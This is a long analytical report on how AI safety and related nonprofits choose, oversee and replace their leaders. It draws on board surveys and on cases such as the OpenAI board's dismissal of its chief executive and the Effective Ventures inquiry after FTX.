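The head of a research organisation has to decide which research to fund, and operations tasks such as running payroll don't teach that skill. 80,000 Hours warns that moving into research later is rarely an option. Ó hÉigeartaigh avoided this problem because he had nearly finished his PhD when he took his first management job.

Some organisations deal with this by splitting the top job. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked with an academic director at Cambridge. At LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI, the executive director, Sam Ramadori, and the scientific director, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, are co-presidents. The split needs clear rules about who has the final word, for example when the scientific director wants to hire three researchers and the executive director thinks there is money for two. Anyone from operations who is offered half of such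 a job should find out who decides before accepting.

Funders may be another obstacle. Donors to a research organisation give partly because they trust the people who choose the research, and may want to hear about it from them. When MacAskill handed over the management of CEA, he continued to handle contact with wealthy individuals. A chief executive in that position can run the organisation well and still depend on someone else to raise money. This worry is plausible, but there seem to be no published figures on whether funders give less to organisations led by former operations staff.

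Growth can also work against existing staff. The Center for AI Safety hired its COO, Josué Estrada, from outside, after a career in philanthropy and technology. In June 2026 it hired a former Google executive, Phil Lau, as vice president of operations (Center for AI Safety, 2026). An organisation that wants someone who has already managed rapid growth may have good reason to hire from outside, but its own operations manager then misses out on the post from which Bourgon, Mac Aulay and Guirado moved up.

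Policy organisations may value contacts in government more than management experience. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, appointed Jenny Marron as its new executive director. She had joined IAPS as director of policy and engagement in October 2024, and had earlier worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* also announced that Zoe Williams would become managing director, a separate senior role overseeing daily operations.

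### How many heads came from operations?

The table classifies the heads of ten organisations by how they got the job, based mainly on the organisations' own pages. Two of them were appointed recently. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on cooperation between AI systems and people, hired Brigit Goebelbecker as its first CEO; she had been working on strategy at the UK's AI Security Institute (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) named Helen Toner interim executive director (CSET, 2025, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*).

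| Organisation | Head | Earlier role | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Malo Bourgon | COO | Operations |
| Center for Humane Technology | Julie Guirado | COO | Operations |
| METR | Beth Barnes | Founder and researcher | Founder |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks | Co-founder and researcher | Founder |
| Secure AI Project | Nick Beckstead | Co-founder, former grantmaker | Founder |
| CSET | Helen Toner (interim) | Strategy and research at CSET | Other inside post |
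| IAPS | Jenny Marron | Director of policy and engagement | Other inside post |
| LawZero | Sam Ramadori | Joined to lead its growth | Outside |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Brigit Goebelbecker | Strategy at a government institute | Outside |
| CEA | Zachary Robinson | Worked at Effective Ventures US | Outside |

Two of the ten came from operations, three were founders, two held other posts in the same organisation and three came from outside. Excluding CEA and the Center for Humane Technology, which work on much more than AI safety, only one of eight came from operations.

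The ten come from a search for announcements, which organisations publish when their leader changes, so the search misses many founders who are still in charge. The true share of leaders who came from operations is therefore probably lower than a fifth. Even if the sample were random, two out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Some of the classifications are debatable. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* announced in June 2026 the appointment of a president from outside the organisation, so two people now share the centre's leadership. Robinson's notice dates from 2023, and Toner's appointment was temporary.

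For someone choosing a career, the chance that an operations worker ends up leading matters more than the share of leaders who came from operations. The field may have about ten researchers for every person in a non-research job. Suppose it has 3,000 researchers and 300 other staff, and that of its 40 organisations, eight are led by someone from operations and 24 by someone from research. About 2.7% of the non-research staff would then lead an organisation, compared with 0.8% of the researchers. Operations could therefore be the better route to leadership even if most leaders came from research. But many researchers work at companies or universities and don't want to run a nonprofit, so the comparison is weak evidence about the chances of two equally ambitious people.

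### Is it different in business?

COOs of large companies sometimes become chief executives, as Tim Cook did at Apple in 2011, but their promotion rates are a poor guide to an AI safety COO's chances. A company's COO often runs the work that earns its money, and Cook had been responsible for Apple's supply chain and sales. At a research nonprofit, the closest equivalent is the research director. The COO usually looks after finance, hiring and offices, which are more like a company's support departments.

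Famous successes such as Cook's also can't show how well COOs do on average. The study of American sales teams found that the best sellers tended to make worse managers, which is a reason for caution. Of the four COOs promoted to lead MIRI, CEA and the Center for Humane Technology, two left within a year, although one of them, Mac Aulay, chose to go. Bourgon, who had a much longer apprenticeship, has lasted more than three years, but four cases are too few to show that the apprenticeship made the difference.

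### What to learn at each step

Someone in a first operations job can learn to work out from a budget how long an organisation's money will last. Suppose an organisation has $3 million and spends $200,000 a month, so it appears to have enough for 15 months. If $600,000 of the $3 million is a grant for a conference, and the monthly figure doesn't include the conference, the organisation has enough for only 12 months. An operations manager who notices this can tell the executive director to start raising money three months earlier.

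A head of operations mostly supervises tasks they have done themselves, while a COO manages managers whose work they may not understand. A COO who came up through events can't check the accounts line by line, but they can ask the finance lead how long it takes to close the books each month, pay an outside accountant to check a sample, and talk to the finance lead's own staff a few times a year. The hardest part is probably to stop redoing the events manager's work, because events is the one area where the COO can see every mistake.

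Fundraising is easier to learn in stages. An operations manager can write the budget for a grant application, then write the report to the funder, join a call with them and finally take charge of a small renewal. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved into grants and fundraising in January 2013, 16 months after starting his first project-management job. An operations manager also has to learn enough about the research to explain why a donor should fund it instead of another group's.

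Strategy is the hardest skill to practise, because the executive director usually makes the big decisions. As an exercise, the COO and executive director can each write down which programmes they would close if income fell by a third, and why, then compare answers. If they disagree, the COO learns what the executive director considers beyond the budget, and the executive director may learn that a favourite programme isn't worth its cost. The board could later read several years of these answers when choosing a successor.

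## What do executive directors and boards do, and who has power over them?

The executive director decides what a nonprofit will do, finds the money for it, hires its senior staff, speaks for it in public and reports to its board.

Much of the strategy in a small nonprofit consists of deciding what not to do. Suppose a 15-person organisation tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A government wants help with a new law, a donor wants tests for biological risks, and the research team wants to finish a paper, but the organisation has enough staff for only two of the three. The executive director chooses which to drop and tells the people who wanted it.

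Donors usually want to hear from the person who chose the organisation's work, so the executive director leads fundraising. The director has to start early, because if a funder takes four months to decide and the money runs out in December, an application in October is too late.

Recruiters can handle most hiring searches, but executive directors usually choose the people who will report to them. Executive directors also speak for the organisation, even when they don't mean to. If one insults an AI company in an interview, the organisation may lose access to that company's models.

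Every few months the executive director reports to the board, normally with the accounts, a summary of the work and a list of decisions that need approval. The board is therefore supposed to judge the director using evidence that comes mostly from the director.

### When the founder is also a researcher

Beth Barnes at METR and Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety are researchers who lead organisations they helped to found. A researcher in charge can judge the research directly and explain it to donors, which an executive director with an operations background may find hard.

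A founder who runs an organisation while still doing research can have little time left for strategy. For example, a founder might work 50 hours a week and spend 20 of them on research. Seven direct reports at 1.5 hours each take 10.5 hours, donors take 8, outside meetings 6 and recruiting 5, which leaves half an hour for strategy. If a COO takes over four of the direct reports, the founder gets six hours back, which is one reason growing organisations hire COOs.

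A COO can't solve the other problem, which is that nobody on staff is well placed to stop the founder's own project. An executive director can tell a research director that an idea has failed, but when one person holds both jobs, only the board can do so, and few board members follow the research closely enough to try.

### What the law expects of a board

In the United States, state law usually requires a nonprofit's board members, or directors, to take reasonable care over decisions, put the organisation's interests ahead of their own, and keep it within its mission and the law. Courts rarely punish directors for an honest, informed decision that turns out badly. But a state's attorney general can sue directors who misuse a charity's money, and the federal tax authority can penalise an insider who takes excessive pay, along with managers who knowingly approved it.

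Charity board members in the UK are called trustees. For England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) lists seven principles that courts have developed for reviewing trustees' decisions. Trustees must act within their powers, in good faith and only in the charity's interests. They must inform themselves, consider everything relevant, ignore what is irrelevant and manage conflicts of interest. Their decision must also be one that a reasonable board could have made.

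A British charity's chief executive is usually not a trustee, because trustees are generally unpaid. In the United States, the executive director often sits on the board, sometimes with a vote. For charities incorporated in California, no more than 49% of directors can be people the charity pays or their close relatives, so a board of three can include only one such person.

### Great power and little attention

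Boards approve budgets, but their most important power is over people. A majority can dismiss the head, add or remove directors, or close the organisation. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* (2022), Holden Karnofsky tries to explain why boards so rarely use this power well. Karnofsky co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and sat on its board and four others when he wrote the essay.

He argues that a job goes well when one person has the power to do it, enough time, clear responsibility, and something to lose if it goes badly. Board members have only the power. Most have other jobs and give the organisation a few hours a year. It is often unclear who is responsible for what, so everyone can assume that someone else is watching. Shareholders can replace a company's board, but only the other board members can remove a member of a nonprofit's board.

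A board member who attends four two-hour meetings a year and reads for two hours before each spends 16 hours a year on the organisation, while the executive director spends about 2,000. Staff also set most of the agenda, so a board could approve four sensible budgets in a row without learning that three senior researchers were about to resign.

Karnofsky wants boards to do a few things thoroughly and otherwise stay out of the way. They should judge the head's performance, choose and assess their own members, examine any decision that would reduce the board's powers, and watch for damage that a new head could not repair. He would pay attention to a financial decision that raises the chance of collapse by ten percentage points, or to a plan to double or halve the staff, but not to ordinary hires.

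Karnofsky's main test for a board member is whether they would get the executive director replaced when this would help the mission, and otherwise leave the director alone. Someone who joined because they like the director may be unwilling to replace them. Celebrities often have too little time, or too little appetite for conflict, and Karnofsky thinks choosing members for their fundraising is bad for governance.

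He also quotes the investor Reid Hoffman, who uses a traffic light to describe how a board sees its chief executive. On green, the chief executive decides and the board advises. On red, the board knows it needs someone else. On yellow, the board has doubts, and Hoffman thinks it should agree on what would resolve them and by when, because a chief executive the board only half trusts can't run the organisation.

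Some readers of the copy of *Nonprofit boards are weird* on LessWrong, a discussion site, disputed parts of this. One pointed out that large funders of small organisations have enormous power over the leader and often investigate thoroughly. The same reader thought that some organisations are so much one person's project that they would not survive a new leader, so the board's real choice is whether to close them. That may be true of a group of four, but it is less convincing for an organisation with 15 staff and several senior researchers. MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) have both outlasted more than one leader.

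### Do surveys of boards agree?

Karnofsky gives no real examples, and as a grantmaker he may have noticed boards mostly when something went wrong. The most thorough check on his claims is Larcker and Meehan's *2015 Survey on Board of Directors of Nonprofit Organizations*, for which Stanford's business school and two partners surveyed 924 directors in autumn 2014.

| Karnofsky's impression | Directors' answers |
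|---|---|
| Boards usually have 3 to 10 members | Median of 12, or 9 at nonprofits with budgets under $500,000 |
| Members often know almost nothing about the organisation | 73% said their board understood its mission and strategy very or extremely well |
| Members are not very engaged | 51% called their board very or extremely engaged, 11% slightly or not at all |
| Many boards don't formally review the head | 74% did so at least once a year, 14% never |
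| Boards rarely assess themselves | 36% never did |
| Boards rarely replace the head | 12% had asked one to leave in the past ten years |

The answers match his view on self-assessment but not on reviews of the head. However, 39% of boards set no annual targets for the head, which makes a review easier to pass. The answers are more favourable than his view on directors' engagement and knowledge, but directors who know little may not realise how little they know.

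Larcker and Meehan interpret their survey results more negatively than the numbers justify. They write that 46% of directors had little or no confidence in the data they used to measure success, but this figure includes everyone who chose the midpoint of a five-point scale. *A deeper look at a new survey of nonprofit boards*, published by In Trust, objected that positive answers outweighed negative ones on the key questions.

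These nonprofits were also older than most AI safety organisations, with a median age of 25 years. The smallest had the least careful boards, with 26% of those with budgets under $500,000 never reviewing the head, compared with 2% of those above $5 million. Because most AI safety nonprofits are young, their boards may behave more like those of the small nonprofits even when their budgets are larger.

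A more recent British survey, the Charity Commission's *Trusteeship* (2025), is closer to Karnofsky on board size. Of 2,194 trustees who answered in summer 2024, 74% sat on boards of four to ten and 12% on boards of three or fewer. About 95% said they understood their role, whereas only 47% in the American survey said their board's members understood their obligations very or extremely well. The gap is partly because the British trustees were rating themselves. More than a third of the British trustees were also chairs or treasurers, and only about one in nine of those invited gave a usable answer.

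Personal contacts matter as much on boards as they do in hiring. According to the law firm Withers' *CC30* (2025), which summarises the same British research, only 6% of trustees had applied through an advert, while the chair had asked 29% to join and another board member had asked 25%. Karnofsky prefers this recruitment by the board to recruitment by the organisation's head. But a new nonprofit has no chair yet, so its founder usually picks the first members.

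BoardSource, an American organisation that trains boards, collects newer data, but only from people who volunteer to respond. Its *Overview of LWI Participants* counts 410 chief executives and 133 board chairs in the 2023 survey. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026) lists among the findings that boards spent too little time learning about their own role and their organisation's programmes, which fits Karnofsky's account.

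### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI safety nonprofits' boards, although anyone could make one from public records. An American charity's Form 990 lists its directors and how many of them are independent. That number can mislead, because a director who works for the charity's largest donor can still count as independent. The British charity register lists each trustee's other trusteeships.

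The known cases suggest a good deal of overlap. In 2023 MIRI's board included Bourgon's predecessor and a co-founder, both of whom still worked there. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Tasha McCauley has been a director of OpenAI and a trustee of Effective Ventures, the British charity that housed CEA. These examples were easy to find because the organisations are prominent, so they can't show how common such ties are.

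An honest board member can still have a conflict of interest. Suppose a board member of one safety nonprofit runs another, and both want the same $1 million grant. Advising the first to apply would hurt the second's chances, and advising it not to would look like sabotage. Usually, the board member declares the conflict, leaves the room and doesn't vote, and the minutes record this.

The remedy works on a board of seven with one conflicted member, but fails when most members share a conflict, for example because one funder pays all their salaries. The Charity Commission warns that conflicts are more likely on small boards, among closely related trustees, and where trustees have interests in organisations the charity deals with. An AI safety nonprofit can easily meet two of these conditions.

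In the Charity Commission's *Research with trustees 2024* (2024), 69% of trustees said that managing conflicts was the whole board's responsibility and 22% said it was the chair's.

Someone from outside the field has fewer such ties. An academic commenting on the EA Forum post *Open board recruitment should be a norm* thought that members from outside effective altruism would reduce perceived conflicts and bring experience of governance at larger nonprofits. But an outsider may be unable to tell whether the research is any good, and will rely on the head to explain it. One or two outsiders on a board of five is a reasonable compromise, since the others can judge the research and the outsiders can question conflicts of interest, such as a donor everyone shares.

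### Fifteen staff, one main funder and a board of three

Suppose the 15-person testing organisation spends $3 million a year, and one funder gives 80% of it, or $2.4 million. The board has three members with one vote each: the founder, who is also the executive director; a friend from the founder's previous laboratory; and an employee of the funder.

Without the main funder, the organisation would have $600,000 a year, enough for three of its 15 staff. If it had $1 million in savings and kept everyone, it would lose $200,000 a month and run out of money after five months. The funder can therefore close the organisation without having a vote on its board. It can also get a project dropped by expressing doubts about it a few months before the grant is due for renewal.

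The board's three votes are worth less than they seem once conflicted members step aside:

| Decision | Who has a conflict | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's pay or dismissal | Founder | Friend and funder's employee |
| Whether to accept the main grant's terms | Funder's employee | Founder and friend |
| Whether to accept a grant that requires a new head | Founder and funder's employee | Friend |

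In the third case, the friend alone would choose between the founder and 12 colleagues' jobs. A board often can't make a valid decision with only one member present, so the organisation might have no lawful way to respond.

A strong funder is sometimes a useful check on a founder. Its grantmaker may read the papers, compare the organisation with ten similar ones and speak to former staff, which is much more than a volunteer board member does in 16 hours a year. A founder who ignores a friendly board will probably listen to a funder who pays for 80% of the work.

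But the funder's main influence is the blunt choice of whether to renew, cut or end a grant, which it usually makes only once every year or two. Funding can also end for reasons unrelated to the organisation's performance, as it did when FTX went bankrupt. And staff who hope to work elsewhere in the field may avoid criticising a funder that supports most of the other employers.

A funder's employee who sits on a nonprofit's board owes loyalty to the nonprofit. But if the funder privately plans to cut its support, the employee may have to hide this from the other directors, who badly need to know. The funder could avoid this conflict by sending a non-voting observer instead, or by relying on the conditions of its grant.

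Adding two directors with no tie to the founder or the funder would leave three people to decide the hardest case. It would also help if the funder promised six months' notice before ending its support, because the organisation, with its savings, would then have 11 months to find money instead of five. Raising another $600,000 a year from other donors would reduce the main funder's share to 60%, but that may take the founder a year or more.

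Karnofsky thinks a year-old nonprofit with three staff can manage with a board of two or three people its founder trusts, provided they would dismiss the founder if necessary. He suggests asking what would happen if the board were inattentive. A reading group would waste some money, but an organisation that holds AI companies' confidential information could do far more harm, so it needs a proper board sooner.

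### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the company that sold its products. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. In protest, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor (Good Morning America, *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*, 2024).

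The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November. According to The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024), Helen Toner, McCauley and Ilya Sutskever lost their seats, and Adam D'Angelo kept his. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman formally returned on 29 November under a new board of three, with Microsoft as a non-voting observer.

In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. The lawyers found that the earlier board had removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board had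 acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The lawyers criticised the board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond to its concerns. The board had expected its actions to ease problems with management and had not foreseen that they would destabilise the company. In Hoffman's terms, it seems to have moved to a red light without a proper yellow-light stage.

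The case shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a head depends in practice on whether staff and funders will accept the decision. A board planning to use that power needs an interim head ready, an explanation it can give to staff, some idea of what the main funders will do, and information from someone other than the head. OpenAI later made changes that address some of these needs, including an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

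The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about whether the dismissal was justified. OpenAI published a summary instead of the full report, and the committee that hired the lawyers belonged to a board formed in the deal that brought Altman back. The case also doesn't show that nonprofit boards are powerless, since one in eight of those in the Stanford survey had asked a head to leave within ten years, mostly without attracting attention. OpenAI's employees had shares that could lose value and another employer ready to hire them. Staff at a 15-person nonprofit have neither, but its board could still lose if the main funder sided with the founder.

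### Effective Ventures after the collapse of FTX

In the second case, a board kept its authority but had prepared badly. When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, Effective Ventures' British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. One of the charity's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund.

The charity reported the matter to its regulator, the Charity Commission, eight days later and excluded both trustees from decisions about the bankruptcy. The remaining trustees set the FTX money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for clearance to deal with funds that might be the proceeds of crime. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December. During the inquiry, the charity took independent legal advice and returned about $4.2 million under a settlement, and the two trustees resigned.

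When the inquiry ended in May 2024, the regulator concluded that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly. It found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But it also found that it had been unclear at times whether the two were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity had given trustees and staff no formal training on conflicts of interest, and had not required new trustees to declare conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed.

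Effective Ventures (2024) says it had begun to strengthen its policies before the inquiry opened. The trustees could respond quickly partly because enough of them had no tie to FTX. If two members of the three-person board in the earlier example had had such ties, only one person would have been left to deal with the bankruptcy, the lawyers and the regulator.

The inquiry's favourable verdict covers only how the trustees protected the charity's money and managed their relationships with funders. The inquiry reached no conclusion on whether they should have been more suspicious of FTX beforehand, and it can't settle whether the two trustees' knowledge of the donor made the charity more trusting.

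The findings on ordinary administration are probably more useful to other nonprofits. Effective Ventures had financial policies, but staff did not always follow them and nobody reviewed them regularly as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022. An AI safety nonprofit that doubles its income in a year can fall behind in the same way, even if all its donors are honest. At each budget meeting, its board could ask both the executive director and the finance manager when someone last checked that staff follow the financial policies.

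## What happens when a leader leaves?

When the head of a nonprofit leaves, the board has to choose a successor. It usually has to appoint an interim leader and decide whether the job should change first. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and 80,000 Hours have published more about how they chose their leaders than AI safety organisations have, so most of the detail here comes from them. Both belonged to Effective Ventures at the time, and its boards had the final say. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, those boards had to deal with the bankruptcy and, within months, with leadership vacancies at both organisations.

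### Notice or emergency

Benjamin Todd's departure from 80,000 Hours was planned, and the organisation needed no interim head. After ten years as chief executive, he had become less excited about overseeing daily operations and asked the board to look into it. The board recommended Howie Lempel, the chief of staff, who was already doing several parts of the job. According to 80,000 Hours (2022), Lempel would take the title that week and the two would finish the handover in about a month.

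Max Dalton left the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in much worse circumstances. In CEA's *Max Dalton transitioning to an advisory role* (2023), he explains that after November 2022 his job changed from building a team, which he loved, to dealing with lawyers, journalists and an uncertain strategy. By February he was close to a crisis and saw a risk that he would "burn out with no handover". He resigned before that happened, so he could still advise his successor.

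Leaders normally decide when to give notice, and many probably wait too long because staff may start looking for other jobs and donors may hold back grants once they hear. A board can make early notice easier by asking the leader every year how long they expect to stay and keeping the answer private.

### The interim head

Dalton wanted to step down immediately, and CEA had no successor lined up. Ben West, a colleague, stepped in as "transition coordinator" to do the minimum needed to keep CEA running. Seven weeks after the resignation, the boards made him interim head. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (2023) gave no end date, but staff betting on an internal prediction market expected the search to take six months to a year. West thought a permanent head should commit to at least four years, and he did not feel able to. This probably helped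 the search, because strong candidates had no reason to think the job was already his.

80,000 Hours had interim leadership for more than a year. Lempel had been chief executive for about six months when Effective Ventures needed an emergency head for its British charity. He took that job, and Brenton Mayer ran 80,000 Hours. Nearly a year later, Lempel (2023) wrote in *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK* that he would not return to 80,000 Hours because he was joining Open Philanthropy.

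80,000 Hours opened its search on 29 November 2023 and announced the result in January, so the search took about two months at most. For the rest of the time its head was away, the organisation was waiting for someone who might return. A board that lends its head to another organisation could set a deadline, perhaps three months later, for the head to choose between the two jobs.

Interim heads can run a budget, but may struggle to hire senior people, who will want to know who their boss will be in a year. They can still speak for the organisation. Helen Toner became interim head of CSET at Georgetown University on 2 September 2025 and, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*, still held that title when she testified to a US Senate committee on 22 April 2026. CSET had about 60 staff under her predecessor, Dewey Murdick, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*.

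Some boards give the interim head the permanent job. Max Dalton had been interim head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) for nine months when its trustees confirmed him, according to CEA's *Max Dalton appointed as CEA's Executive Director* (2019). Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a share of their income to charity, took about ten weeks to do so in 2024. Its board had already seen the interim head, Sjir Hoeijmakers, run the organisation during the previous chief executive's parental leave, but it still interviewed five finalists. Watching an interim head do the job gives a board better evidence than an interview, but outsiders may not apply if they assume the board has already chosen.

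### What is the job now?

Before advertising for a new leader, a board should decide whether it wants someone to continue the current strategy or to replace it. A leader's reason for leaving can raise doubts about the strategy that a better manager couldn't settle. For example, Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk after coming to doubt that anyone can know whether work to prevent futures with vast suffering does more good than harm, as he explained in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*.

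CEA's boards appointed Dalton, Claire Zabel and Michelle Hutchinson to run the search. In *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director*, the three said they would welcome candidates who wanted to make significant changes to CEA, even to its name. One reader replied that a new head and a new strategy were two complicated changes to make at once, and asked for a chance to comment before CEA committed to any significant change of strategy.

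The committee left the plan open because some of its best candidates wanted big changes and might not have taken a job with a fixed one. But the board then chooses a strategy by choosing a person, and if it likes a candidate, it may accept a plan it would have rejected from anyone else. A board could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on two or three things that must not change, such as the organisation's independence from AI companies.

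80,000 Hours also changed its strategy after Niel Bowerman became its head. The selection committee had expected him to shift the strategy to keep up with events, and by September 2025 the organisation had narrowed its main focus to helping people work on the transition to very capable AI.

### The search and the choice

The committee searching for CEA's new CEO expected to approach 10 to 30 people but contacted more than 150, from over 400 nominations. Dalton (2023), in *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO*, reported at the end of August that the committee had spoken to about 60 people and received over 25 applications. Around 20 candidates wrote the beginnings of a strategy for CEA, and the committee called referees for about 15. It was then assessing fewer than five in depth, with about ten others on hold.

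Dalton thought the early reference calls, which employers usually leave until last, were especially useful. He also listed mistakes. The committee had tried out an early test on people with less experience than the real candidates, so it revealed less than he had hoped. Outreach began about two weeks later than it could have. A few of the best candidates got standardised messages and seemed to feel less valued.

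A reader asked why no experienced executive recruiter was running the search. Caitlin Elizondo, who advised the committee, replied that outside firms had often been unhelpful or harmful when a decision required knowing the organisation well. The committee had paid a consultant to suggest names and found this slightly useful. The reader thought a competent firm could probably learn what CEA valued, and could at least help judge candidates. Dalton had got some of that help more cheaply by talking about once a week to an adviser who had hired more executives than he had.

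In December 2023 the boards unanimously accepted the committee's choice, Zachary Robinson. He was then running Effective Ventures' American charity, whose board formally made the appointment, so he took no part in the decision. A committee member later said Robinson had been among the five to ten most promising people from the start, and that the search had taken too much time. One critic said CEA had wasted the other applicants' time to hire the obvious insider.

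The committee member defended the search by saying that some of the other leading candidates had been unknown to the committee at first, and that a thorough search gave staff and the board more confidence in the result. Both are real benefits, but they don't require 20 people to write strategies. A committee could spend a month assessing the five best candidates it already knows, and widen the search only if none is good enough. It would miss some unknown candidates, but that matters less when an emergency has already left the organisation without a permanent head.

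When 80,000 Hours chose its next CEO, it had three internal candidates, dozens of people others had suggested and dozens of applicants. In *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*, Wiblin (2024) explained that a five-member committee scored the top candidates on qualities such as judgement, resilience and knowledge of the organisation. The committee used staff surveys, take-home tests and each candidate's account of their biggest successes and mistakes, and consulted both former chief executives.

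Former heads know what the job involves, but they may favour someone who will protect their decisions. CEA gave Dalton one of three places on the committee, while 80,000 Hours only asked Todd and Lempel for their views. Only asking for the former head's views is safer if the board thinks they made serious mistakes, because candidates can criticise those mistakes freely.

### Handover

Giving What We Can made Hoeijmakers interim head on 2 September, and the departing chief executive stayed until 3 October to help, according to *Stepping down from GWWC*. Staff therefore knew who was in charge during the overlap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a larger nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, planned a different handover for 2025. NTI said its chief executive, Ernest Moniz, would stay in post until his successor arrived, but its president and COO would leave in June. This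 avoids an interim head, but the new chief executive may arrive after the person who ran daily operations has left.

Promoting an insider also opens a second vacancy. In late 2025 PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, announced a new chief executive who had led its French branch. The announcement, *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, also named his replacement in France. When 80,000 Hours advertised for a new chief executive, it also advertised for someone to fill whatever post an internal appointee might leave.

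Filling a vacancy at one organisation can also create one at another. Effective Ventures filled its emergency post with the head of 80,000 Hours, and CEA later hired the head of Effective Ventures' American charity, which then needed a new head. Few people in the field can do these jobs, so one departure can leave two or three boards searching for a leader in turn.

### When the founder leaves

A founder often holds the strategy in their head, knows the donors personally and has hired most of the staff. Each of these makes a departure harder, and if all three are true, the board may find out only afterwards how much the organisation depended on one person. Staff may also be loyal enough to leave with the founder or another leader, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do when they said they would follow Sam Altman to Microsoft.

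"Founder's syndrome" is the usual name for a situation in which a founder keeps so much control that the board and staff can't run the organisation without them. The research on it is thin. *Toward an Understanding of Founder's Syndrome* (Block and Rosenberg, 2002) compared founders with other nonprofit heads and found that founders had more influence over their boards. Founders often pick their first boards and lead younger, smaller organisations, so the comparison can't show that a founder's personality explains the difference.

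Paul Christiano, a founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), left in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of the most capable models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* lists Hilton, an ARC researcher, as executive director. By 22 July 2026 Christiano described himself as executive director again, and Hilton had stayed on as vice president of research.

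ARC's research seems to have continued without its founder in charge. One researcher wrote on ARC's website that 2025 had brought the fastest progress they had seen since 2022. That is an insider's impression, and Christiano may have kept contributing, since ARC credits him as a co-author of some of its work. Losing a founder is also easier for a few mathematicians with an agreed research agenda than for an organisation that depends on its founder to raise $5 million a year or negotiate with governments.

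Christiano now also sits on ARC's three-member board. Other founders have joined or stayed on boards after handing over the top job. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, chairs its board, and a co-founder of Rethink Charity stayed on its board to support his successor. MIRI's board included Malo Bourgon's predecessor in 2023.

The best evidence on what happens when a departing leader stays on as board chair comes from business. In *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair* (2012), Timothy Quigley and Donald Hambrick examined 181 changes of chief executive at technology companies. Where the predecessor stayed as chair, the new chief executive made fewer strategic changes, and the company's performance stayed closer to its earlier level. That could suit a nonprofit whose strategy is working, but it is a bad arrangement for a board that appointed someone to change direction.

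A founder can instead stay as an employee. At IAPS, co-founder Peter Wildeford moved from chief advisory executive to chief strategy officer when Jenny Marron became executive director. The new head can usually manage a founder who is an employee, and in principle dismiss them, whereas a founder on the board can vote to dismiss the new head. If the founder must have a board seat, the other members could exclude the founder from the new head's performance review for the first two years and ask staff to take complaints to the new head first.

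The table shows how long each organisation went without a permanent head and what the previous one did next.

| Organisation | Departing head | In charge in between | Successor | Departing head's next role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Benjamin Todd (co-founder) | No gap | Howie Lempel, chief of staff | President, without set duties |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022–2024 | Howie Lempel | Brenton Mayer, over a year | Niel Bowerman, from inside | Open Philanthropy |
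| CEA, 2023–2024 | Max Dalton | Ben West, about a year | Zachary Robinson, from Effective Ventures | Adviser |
| Giving What We Can, 2024 | Chief executive | Sjir Hoeijmakers, about ten weeks | Sjir Hoeijmakers | Helped for a month |
| ARC, 2024–2026 | Paul Christiano (founder) | Jacob Hilton, as executive director | Paul Christiano | Government, then back |
| CSET, from 2025 | Dewey Murdick | Helen Toner, at least seven months | None named by April 2026 | Another post at Georgetown |

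The shortest gaps between leaders were at organisations where the board already knew someone who had done part of the job. The longest were at the two whose heads left because of the FTX collapse, so the difference also reflects how much else the boards had to deal with. Founders and heads who left after a quarrel may be missing from these cases, because organisations tend to announce smooth departures in more detail.

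### How many nonprofits have a plan?

Most American nonprofits have no written succession plan. BoardSource's *Leading with Intent* (2017) found that 27% had one. *Daring to Lead* (2011), a survey of more than 3,000 executive directors by CompassPoint and the Meyer Foundation, found that 17% did. The two samples differ, so the difference doesn't show that planning became more common. Both surveys are old and cover nonprofits of every kind, and there seems to be no equivalent figure for AI safety organisations.

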